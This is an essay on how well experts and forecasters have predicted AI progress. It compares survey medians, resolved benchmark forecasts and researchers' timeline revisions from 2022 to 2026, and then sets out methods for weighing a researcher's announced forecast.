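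*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median forecast moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 13-year shift represents a modest change in near-term probabilities. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 2060 gives a 17% chance of arrival within ten years of 2023, and a median of 2047 gives 25%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

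The 2022 and 2023 figures also come from different samples, so the shift between them doesn't show how far any individual moved. The size of the shift also depends on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves. For example, Grace and colleagues put the 2016 respondents' median for an AI-written bestseller at 2049, while Zhang's team, who combined the forecasts differently, put it at 2059. The 2019 respondents expected one by 2034, which is earlier than both estimates.

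The next survey went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents also made one of the largest visible errors in the record, on mathematics.

### Milestones that arrived early and late

Smaller milestones are a better test of expert predictions than human-level AI because many of their predicted dates have passed. The 2016 respondents gave dates for 32 of them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares those forecasts with events up to 2023, and the results were mixed.

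| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Sort much longer lists than any in training | 2021 | 2022 |
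| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not by 2023 |

Researchers' forecasts were four or five years too late for writing and code, and too early for a video game, learning games quickly and laundry. One explanation is that language models, which few people had foreseen as a general method, brought several language milestones forward together. If so, the errors on those milestones share a cause, and a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent.

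The same respondents gave especially long timelines for automating their own jobs. Their median forecast for AI researchers was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, compared with about 10 to 20 years for shop assistants. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If that proves even roughly right, the 2016 forecast will have been wrong by at least as much as any of the pioneers' predictions.

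The forecast for mathematics has already proved wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

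Other forecasters had expected a solution sooner, but few this soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median forecast among the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

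The researchers' median was 28 years too late, but that gap exaggerates their error. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year. Both groups were surprised, and someone who had given 25% would deserve about six times as much credit as the researchers on this question. But one in 25 events that are correctly given a 4% chance will happen.

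Lists of forecasts overtaken by events make forecasters look too slow, which is the opposite of the bias in lists of failed predictions about human-level AI. A median of 2054 can prove too late in 2026, but it can't prove too early until 2054. A list of striking errors compiled today will therefore include many distant forecasts that were too late and none that were too early. The fairest evidence comes from sets of questions that all resolve on dates set in advance, whatever the outcome.

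### The scored forecasts of the 2020s

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted threats to humanity and related developments. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

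| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four questions depended on how fast language models improved. If one misjudgement about that caused all four misses, the evidence for the experts' view of AI is closer to a single ratio of about 3. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence.

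The experts' advantage may also reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields, which makes their forecasts look better when progress is fast. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable power would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual total was 0.01 million.

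Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

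A different group did much better on AI. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, forecast where several measures would stand a year later. They were fairly junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The next table shows their results, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
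|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

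Some of these forecasts were too high and others too low. The benchmark forecasts were close overall, but the revenue forecasts were far too low. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have produced only $19 billion.

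Since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected monthly forecasts from hundreds of experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

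The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, which was not a conservative estimate at the time. But it put almost no probability on a single new model doubling the record.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, made the broadest comparison in October 2026. He scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
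|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
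| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In his two benchmark forecasts, Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel did. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

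Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The newsletter readers, who were among the people most enthusiastic about AI, expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too high.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so the two should take about the same time. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

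His comparison covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to include. But its main result, that superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, agrees with the persuasion tournament. This pattern may be changing, since by spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

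### What success on benchmarks says about larger dates

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to infer that a researcher who has predicted benchmark scores well is more believable on the date of human-level AI. The project considered the inference because the newsletter readers had been about right on benchmarks and their median for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI's results support the project's judgment, since respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The respondents with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

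People can expect the same benchmark scores and still have very different timelines, because they disagree about what a high score means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. If both expect a score of 80% next year and are right, the likelihood ratio between their timelines is 1, so even an impressive forecast doesn't favour either timeline.

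Benchmarks provide some evidence when forecasters disagree about the scores themselves. The respondents with shorter timelines had generally predicted higher scores on FrontierMath, so the jump to 94% in 2026 should count somewhat in their favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how much lower the others' forecasts were. The scores also provide little evidence about tasks that no benchmark measures well. RE-Bench consists of seven well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves several projects at once and very large codebases.

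Revenue may be a better test of usefulness, since companies usually pay for AI only if they expect it to help them. Even the most bullish forecasters underestimated revenue, which is evidence against the view that AI has become more impressive without becoming much more useful. This evidence is limited because revenue also depends on prices, competition and investors' enthusiasm.

In the persuasion tournament, participants' short-term accuracy, measured on the 38 resolved questions, had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The estimates concerned catastrophe, not timelines, and only some of the questions were about AI. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the winners of a short-term contest as authorities on events decades away. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have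 affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Whether to correct today's forecasts for yesterday's errors

If most recent forecasters have expected AI to progress too slowly, an onlooker might shorten every timeline they hear. The argument for doing so is that forecasters have kept making the same error. They underestimated AI benchmark results in 2022, most of Todd's fellow panellists did so in 2025, and the panel did so again in spring 2026, after years of warnings. An onlooker who can predict which way others will revise their forecasts should adjust before they do.

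The field's history is a reason to be careful when correcting for past optimism. Experts who had seen the pioneers' optimistic predictions fail largely stopped discussing human-level AI, and the same caution may have produced some of the slow forecasts of the 2010s. Simon predicted that computer chess would take ten years to reach champion level, and it took forty. Someone in 2012 who applied the same fourfold correction to the typical prediction of twenty years would have expected human-level AI around 2092. Assuming it arrives this century, even LEAP's rather conservative experts in 2026 give it a 75% chance of arriving by 2065.

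Forecasters have also already corrected themselves. The survey median moved by 13 years, and between summer 2025 and spring 2026 LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did. Sarma and colleagues find the general shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But people using all three methods had seen the same new AI systems, so their agreement partly reflects shared evidence. Someone who shortens a forecast because earlier forecasts underestimated the pace of progress may be counting the evidence from those systems twice.

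Where a correction is justified, it should apply only to the part of the forecast that has proved too slow. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Suppose a forecaster splits the 24 years to 2050 into 8 years for AI to master the necessary skills and 16 for it to apply them reliably and cheaply in every office job. If AI is mastering the skills twice as fast as the panel expected, the 8 years become 4 and the date moves to 2046. Halving the whole period would give 2038, but nothing in the benchmark record supports such a large correction.

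The correction also depends on whose forecast it is. Superforecasters have underestimated benchmark scores a year ahead often enough that their estimates deserve some upward adjustment, while a company leader's prediction probably needs a longer deadline. The AI Futures Project has no consistent error to correct. In summer 2026, it estimated that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario, so the scenario was slightly too fast. A few months later, Lifland and colleagues found that AI was speeding up research more than their August forecasts had allowed for. Their dates for 2027 already include that surprise, so shortening them again because the August forecasts were too slow would correct the same error twice.

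## What followed earlier abrupt revisions

The record of AI predictions shows how researchers have erred in general, but a forecaster who has just read an announcement wants to know what happened after earlier ones like it. The table lists eight that have usable forecasts from both before and after. Two come from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks.

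| Revision | Before | After | Main stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Median 2050 | Median 2040 | Automating AI research alone could transform the world | Shorter forecasts |
| Hinton, spring 2023 | 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years | Digital intelligence may beat biological | Nearly the same range in 2025 |
| Bengio, summer 2023 | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Range still open |
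| Kokotajlo, during 2025 | Median 2027 | Median 2030 | Progress slower than in AI 2027 | Reversed in 2026 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 25% by end of 2028 | 15% | GPT-5 and the year's other results | Reversed in 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 24-hour tasks by end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hard to measure |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks | Shortened again |
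| Greenblatt, 2026 | 15% by end of 2028 | Just under 30% | AI completing very large software tasks | Date still open |

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Reports of Hinton's old forecast differ. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. Two months later, after he left Google, Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quoted his old estimate as 30 to 50 years or even longer. His new range was 5 to 20 years, though Technology Times also quotes him as unwilling to rule out a hundred years, or just one or two.

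The reason he stressed was an argument, not a new result. He had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare, Brown reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Identical copies of a program can learn from different data and share what they learn, which brains can't do. Anyone could assess that argument without knowing who made it, and it has more to do with how capable AI could become than with how soon.

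In April 2025 Hinton gave a range of 4 to 19 years and a good chance of superintelligence within 10. That range runs from 2029 to 2044, a year later than the 2028 to 2043 implied by his spring 2023 range of 5 to 20 years. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* called the new estimate a significant acceleration, and Hinton did say that AI had developed faster than he expected. The "good chance" within 10 years may still have been a real shortening, because in his 2024 Romanes Lecture, as Analytics India Magazine reported, he had given a probability of only 0.5 that AI would be smarter than people within 20.

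Bengio stated his new forecast more precisely than his old one. In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had previously expected human-level AI within a few decades to a century (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). The next month, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gave the old range as "decades to centuries" and the new one as 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. ChatGPT had surprised him by largely mastering language. GPT-4 then showed progress on deliberate reasoning, apparently from more computing power and data rather than any new principle.

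He also had some private evidence from over two years of work on a way of training networks that might give them the reasoning ability they lacked. This work made him think a breakthrough could be close. AI companies released reasoning models the following year, so he was right about that, whether or not his own approach contributed.

Suppose Bengio's old view amounted to a median of 50 years. With a constant yearly chance, that gives a 24% probability within 20 years. If he split the remaining 10% of his new forecast evenly between earlier and later dates, his new probability is 95%, so the revision multiplied the odds by about 60. Two chatbots are strong evidence, but probably not enough to justify so large a change. More likely, his old view was never a careful estimate. Bengio wrote that for most of his career the systems in his laboratory had seemed too far from human abilities for the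 question to matter much.

According to the TIME article *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio and Hinton reached similar conclusions without talking to each other. So neither copied the other, but both had seen the same chatbots, and forecasters should count their agreement as two expert readings of the same evidence.

Neither range can fail before 2028. If AI matches people across the board in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks likely, Bengio will have given that outcome only about a 5% chance, and one of the most dramatic shortenings on record will have been too cautious.

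### Cotra in 2022 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain as a guide. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and credits it with predicting the AI boom, but says its main forecast, centred on the 2050s, is no longer plausible.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. By her own calculation, the likelihood ratio was about 3. Her most important reason was that she had lowered her bar from an AI able to do nearly all scientific work to one able to automate AI research, because she thought the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She had also found that her starting figure for computing power per dollar was nearly ten times too low. She ranked fast progress on some benchmarks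 lower among her reasons.

Much of Cotra's revision came from correcting her report and changing the milestone, so an onlooker who tripled their own odds in response would have mistaken those changes for news about AI. The revision was not sudden either, since she described the post as a catalogue of gradual changes over two years. She also acknowledged pressures in both directions. She suspected that she was moving too slowly, because a larger change would make her earlier view look less reasonable, but most of her friends believed in short timelines and she seldom heard anyone criticise hers as too short.

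Cotra's 2026 revision concerned a measurable quantity, METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. On 14 January, when the record was about five hours, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and that she now expected over 100 hours.

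If her January uncertainty was roughly symmetrical in doublings, she gave 100 hours or more about a 1% chance. Seven weeks later she put it at better than even, which multiplies the odds by about 100. METR's estimate was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it justifies part of the move. Her January forecast implied a doubling every five months or so, and at that pace 12 hours in February becomes about 48 by December. Reaching 100 also requires faster doubling, about every three and a quarter months.

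Cotra had other evidence for that. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. Also, her January range was probably too narrow, which would make the surprise look larger than it was.

Later results, including the doubling of METR's record 80% time horizon that spring, support the direction of Cotra's revision. Someone who copied her in March would have been right to expect faster progress, but may never learn whether AI has passed a 50% time horizon of 100 hours. Cotra herself doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test it.

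### Whether famous revisions led the crowd

If a crowd of forecasters has already moved, a famous person's announcement is more likely to be a late reaction to the same evidence. Metaculus has asked forecasters about two milestones for years. "Weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a handful of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. General AI must also pass a two-hour interrogation by people trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a car from a demonstration. The table gives the crowd's median dates for both.

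| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

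The figures for spring 2022 and 2023 are from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved about 17 years earlier between spring and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. On 24 March 2023, the day before CBS published its interview with Hinton, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that the date was about ten years away. The midpoint of Hinton's 5-to-20-year range was 2035. A forecaster who switched from Metaculus to Hinton because newspapers reported a dramatic shortening of his timeline would have moved to a later date.

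Hinton and Bengio therefore revised their timelines after this crowd did. The crowd did not follow their revisions, and its date for general AI was still in the early 2030s three years later, according to a copy of the question saved in March 2026 on Longterm Wiki. Cotra revised her timeline in 2022 while the crowd was moving the same way. But not every group of forecasters had moved. In October 2022, the persuasion tournament's superforecasters still gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while Samotsvety, another respected team, put the chance of AGI by then at 31% in January 2023.

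Kokotajlo was giving dates around 2030 by November 2020, while the Metaculus crowd still forecast general AI for 2057 as late as spring 2022. The crowd's forecast has now moved to roughly his date. Someone who adopted his view in 2020 would have reached today's consensus well before the crowd did. This doesn't prove him right, since the crowd may be wrong and its milestone differs from his.

The Metaculus crowd's own forecasts have swung widely, which is a reason not to treat them as a neutral standard. Its date for weakly general AI fell to 2032 in the summer of 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021 and was back in the 2020s a year later. In the comments on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), readers wondered whether the date had risen because GPT-4 had not appeared, then fallen because Google released its PaLM model. Another reader warned that the question's four tasks were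 already nearly solved and that passing them would fall far short of automating human work.

Extrapolating the crowd's revisions is even worse. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a line to the forecasts since the start of 2022. The predicted date was moving 16 years earlier per year, which implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. Another reader pointed out that the data also fitted a single steep drop in early 2022 followed by little change.

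Metaculus forecasters moved only slightly around the November 2026 update. Their median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* is now 29 April 2030, about six months earlier than the median of 8 November 2030 in the months before. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, that shift raises the probability of arrival by the end of 2028 from about 32% to 35%. Metaculus lists the update among the factors bearing on the question, so many of these forecasters had presumably seen it, and on average they gave it little weight beyond what they already believed.

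### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland make better test cases than Hinton, because they publish numbers and say why they changed them. Both shortened their timelines for years. The AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts lists Kokotajlo's median year for AGI as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020.

The first two dates are inferences. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%, so a 10-percentage-point increase became a 20-year shift in the median. The November figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so the next 20-year shift may partly reflect the change in milestone.

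Lifland moved his median from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. By April 2025 it was 2031, and he had revised it five times in a row, always to an earlier date. Medians tend to drift later while a milestone fails to arrive, so a run like this suggests that he responded too slowly to the evidence and that anyone copying him would have too.

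Both men then lengthened their timelines, and shortened them again in 2026. The next table gives their medians for AGI. It also gives the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 that a forecaster would get by adopting each median and assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | By end of 2028 | Lifland's median | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 67% | 2032 | 31% |
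| April 2025 | 2028 | 55% | 2031 | 34% |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 41% | 2033 | 26% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 34% | January 2035 | 20% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 45% | Mid-2033 | 23% |

Kokotajlo gave several reasons for lengthening his timeline. In February 2025 an argument by Lifland and a colleague persuaded him that AI still had to close several gaps between scoring well on benchmarks and doing real work. He thought he had been receptive because training ever larger models was yielding less than before. In August he largely agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, who had just lengthened his own timeline, and in November he said events were running somewhat behind AI 2027.

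The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave more specific reasons for the shortening. New models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024, and METR had revised its method in a way that made the trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human software engineers. He changed it from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

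A simple calculation shows how sensitive such dates are. The record at 80% success was then about 1.5 hours. Three years of work, or about 6,000 hours, is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months and 48 months if each takes 4. Lowering the target to one year of work reduces the 48 months to 42. The group's own model lets the doublings speed up, so its dates are earlier, but in this calculation a six-week change in one uncertain input moves the result by a year and a half. A few months of data can therefore justify a large revision, and the next few months can easily reverse it.

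Some of the lengthening in timelines had a solid basis. The project compared events with its scenario and found them moving at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, so Kokotajlo was right to drop 2027. But at that pace the automated coder would arrive in 2028, and by January he was giving late 2029. The trend in task length had not slowed during 2025 either. Mostly, people had changed how they interpreted it. Many had expected reasoning models to bring progress faster than the trend, and were disappointed when the trend merely continued.

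Others reacted in the same way. Wiblin recalls that short timelines became widespread in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that by the second half of the year forecasts were even longer than before those models appeared. Everyone could have been responding to the same evidence or to one another, and Kokotajlo's reliance on Greenblatt suggests some of each. The April update gave a little weight to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner, so opinions also helped move the dates earlier again.

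The small August revision is the least informative. On the 16th, the AI Futures Project published forecasts with slightly earlier dates than April's, using two new methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. But the project also newly assumed that nobody would slow development, so a forecaster who copied the revision might have been responding only to that new assumption.

A forecaster who copied each of Kokotajlo's five probabilities would have an average Brier score only 0.013 worse than one who stayed at their average of 48% throughout, whichever way the question resolves. This is because the average Brier score of a series of forecasts equals the score of their average plus their variance, which here is 0.013. The swings also don't show that he was irrational. The squared changes add up to about 0.05, while under the movement test a Bayesian starting at 67% can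 average 0.22. The main expense would have come from changing plans each time, such as hiring for a 2027 deadline and then cancelling.

Which of the two men a forecaster copied mattered more. At the start of 2025, their medians implied probabilities 36 points apart, although they worked on the same project and saw the same evidence. Neither man's implied probability changed by that much over the next fifteen months.

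### Later dates, and people who held their position

Greenblatt's August 2025 revision shows that a well-reasoned lengthening of timelines can be of little use a few months later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 170 days. At that rate, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, and Greenblatt thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially around then. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 25% to about 15%.

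In 2026 he reversed this and went further. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be much faster. His new probability was just under 30%.

A reader of the April update pointed out that the faster trend alone would bring month-long tasks forward by only about six months, while Greenblatt's median had moved by two years. Greenblatt replied that he had also changed his mind about how much AI would accelerate research and how soon the trend would steepen. Others could accept every measurement and still reasonably reject these judgements about the future. Greenblatt described his own views as not very stable on reflection.

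People who don't change their minds are easy to leave out of a record like this because they have no revision to announce. Gary Marcus, who has been steadily sceptical for years, dismissed AI 2027 as a "work of fiction". He also judged Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics to be fantasy, and this judgement, one of his more specific ones, proved wrong within about a year. That counts against his view of what current methods can do. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will match people at everything, because he could be wrong about mathematics and still be right that other abilities will take decades.

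Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has a reputation as a sceptic. Yet Bengio told the Senate that LeCun, too, now thought human-level AI was plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. Hinton and LeCun differed on whether researchers already had the necessary ingredients. Hinton believed they probably did, while LeCun and Bengio thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. If Bengio summarised his colleague's view accurately, the press presented Hinton and LeCun as opposites even though their timelines overlapped, and anyone who thought LeCun was predicting a distant date was relying on his tone rather than his forecast.

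### What the later results can support

Since 2023, AI has advanced much faster than Hinton's and Bengio's old forecasts implied. Reasoning models, software agents that work for hours, and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem are all far more likely if human-level AI arrives by the 2040s than if it takes a century. Both men were right to shorten their timelines, and so was Cotra in 2022.

The same results are weak evidence about which of the new dates is best. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2040 would both have predicted rapid progress by 2026. If the first gave this year's results a probability of 60% and the second 40%, the likelihood ratio between their views is only 1.5. To judge between them, a forecaster would need to know what each expected by now, and hardly anyone except the AI Futures Project wrote that down.

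The eight revisions also come from only three episodes, in which timelines shortened in 2022 and 2023, lengthened in 2025 and shortened again in 2026. People within each episode had mostly seen the same models. Three episodes are too few to calculate a success rate, and press coverage helped determine which revisions were counted. Reporters covered a "godfather" of AI who had become alarmed, but a professor who quietly shortened a forecast from 40 years to 30 is probably missing from every list.

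This comparison also depends on when it is made. In January 2026, after Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt had all moved to later dates, the short timelines of early 2025 looked like the mistake, but by the end of the year the lengthening did. If progress slows in 2027, opinion may turn again, even with the milestones still unresolved. Of the three episodes, the lengthening of 2025 is the best warning against copying revisions, because informed people had sensible reasons for it and most of it was reversed within nine months.

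## Working out how far to move

Three episodes of revision are too few to show how much of a researcher's change a forecaster should copy, so the forecaster has to work it out for each announcement. The forecaster first writes down a probability, updates it on the public evidence, and only then considers what the researcher's judgement adds. The researcher's number already reflects most of that evidence, so someone who starts from that number will find it hard to separate the evidence from the judgement.

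### Before looking at the researcher's number

Writing down their own forecast first may lead forecasters to give the researcher's forecast too little weight. Yaniv (2012) argues that people who already hold an opinion underweight other people's opinions, while people without one come closer to weighing them equally. Similarly, Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining two other people's, although the feedback on past accuracy was identical. Forecasters can treat their own forecast as someone else's by labeling it "forecaster A" and combining it with the researcher's as if for a client.

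In the second step, it helps to update on each claim separately. Davidson did this in *Updates from METR report* (2026), two days after the AI Futures Project's November revision. He considered separately how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. METR's report on Anthropic moved him strongly towards an earlier date for automation, but only moderately towards expecting continued acceleration.

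He treats the acceleration as a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The report made him much more confident that better models supply more labour. It hardly changed his view of how much that labour achieves, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. He added that people who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up should become more confident that a given effort produces better models, since something made progress faster. A forecaster who applied his strong update on automation to a question about superintelligence would move too far.

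### Averaging log-odds

For the third step, forecasters often use a weighted average of log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% becomes 0, 20% becomes about −1.39 and 80% becomes +1.39. Suppose a forecaster gives the researcher a weight of w, and gives the remaining 1 − w to everything else, such as a private model, base rates and other experts:

forecaster's log-odds = (1 − w) × log-odds from everything else + w × researcher's log-odds

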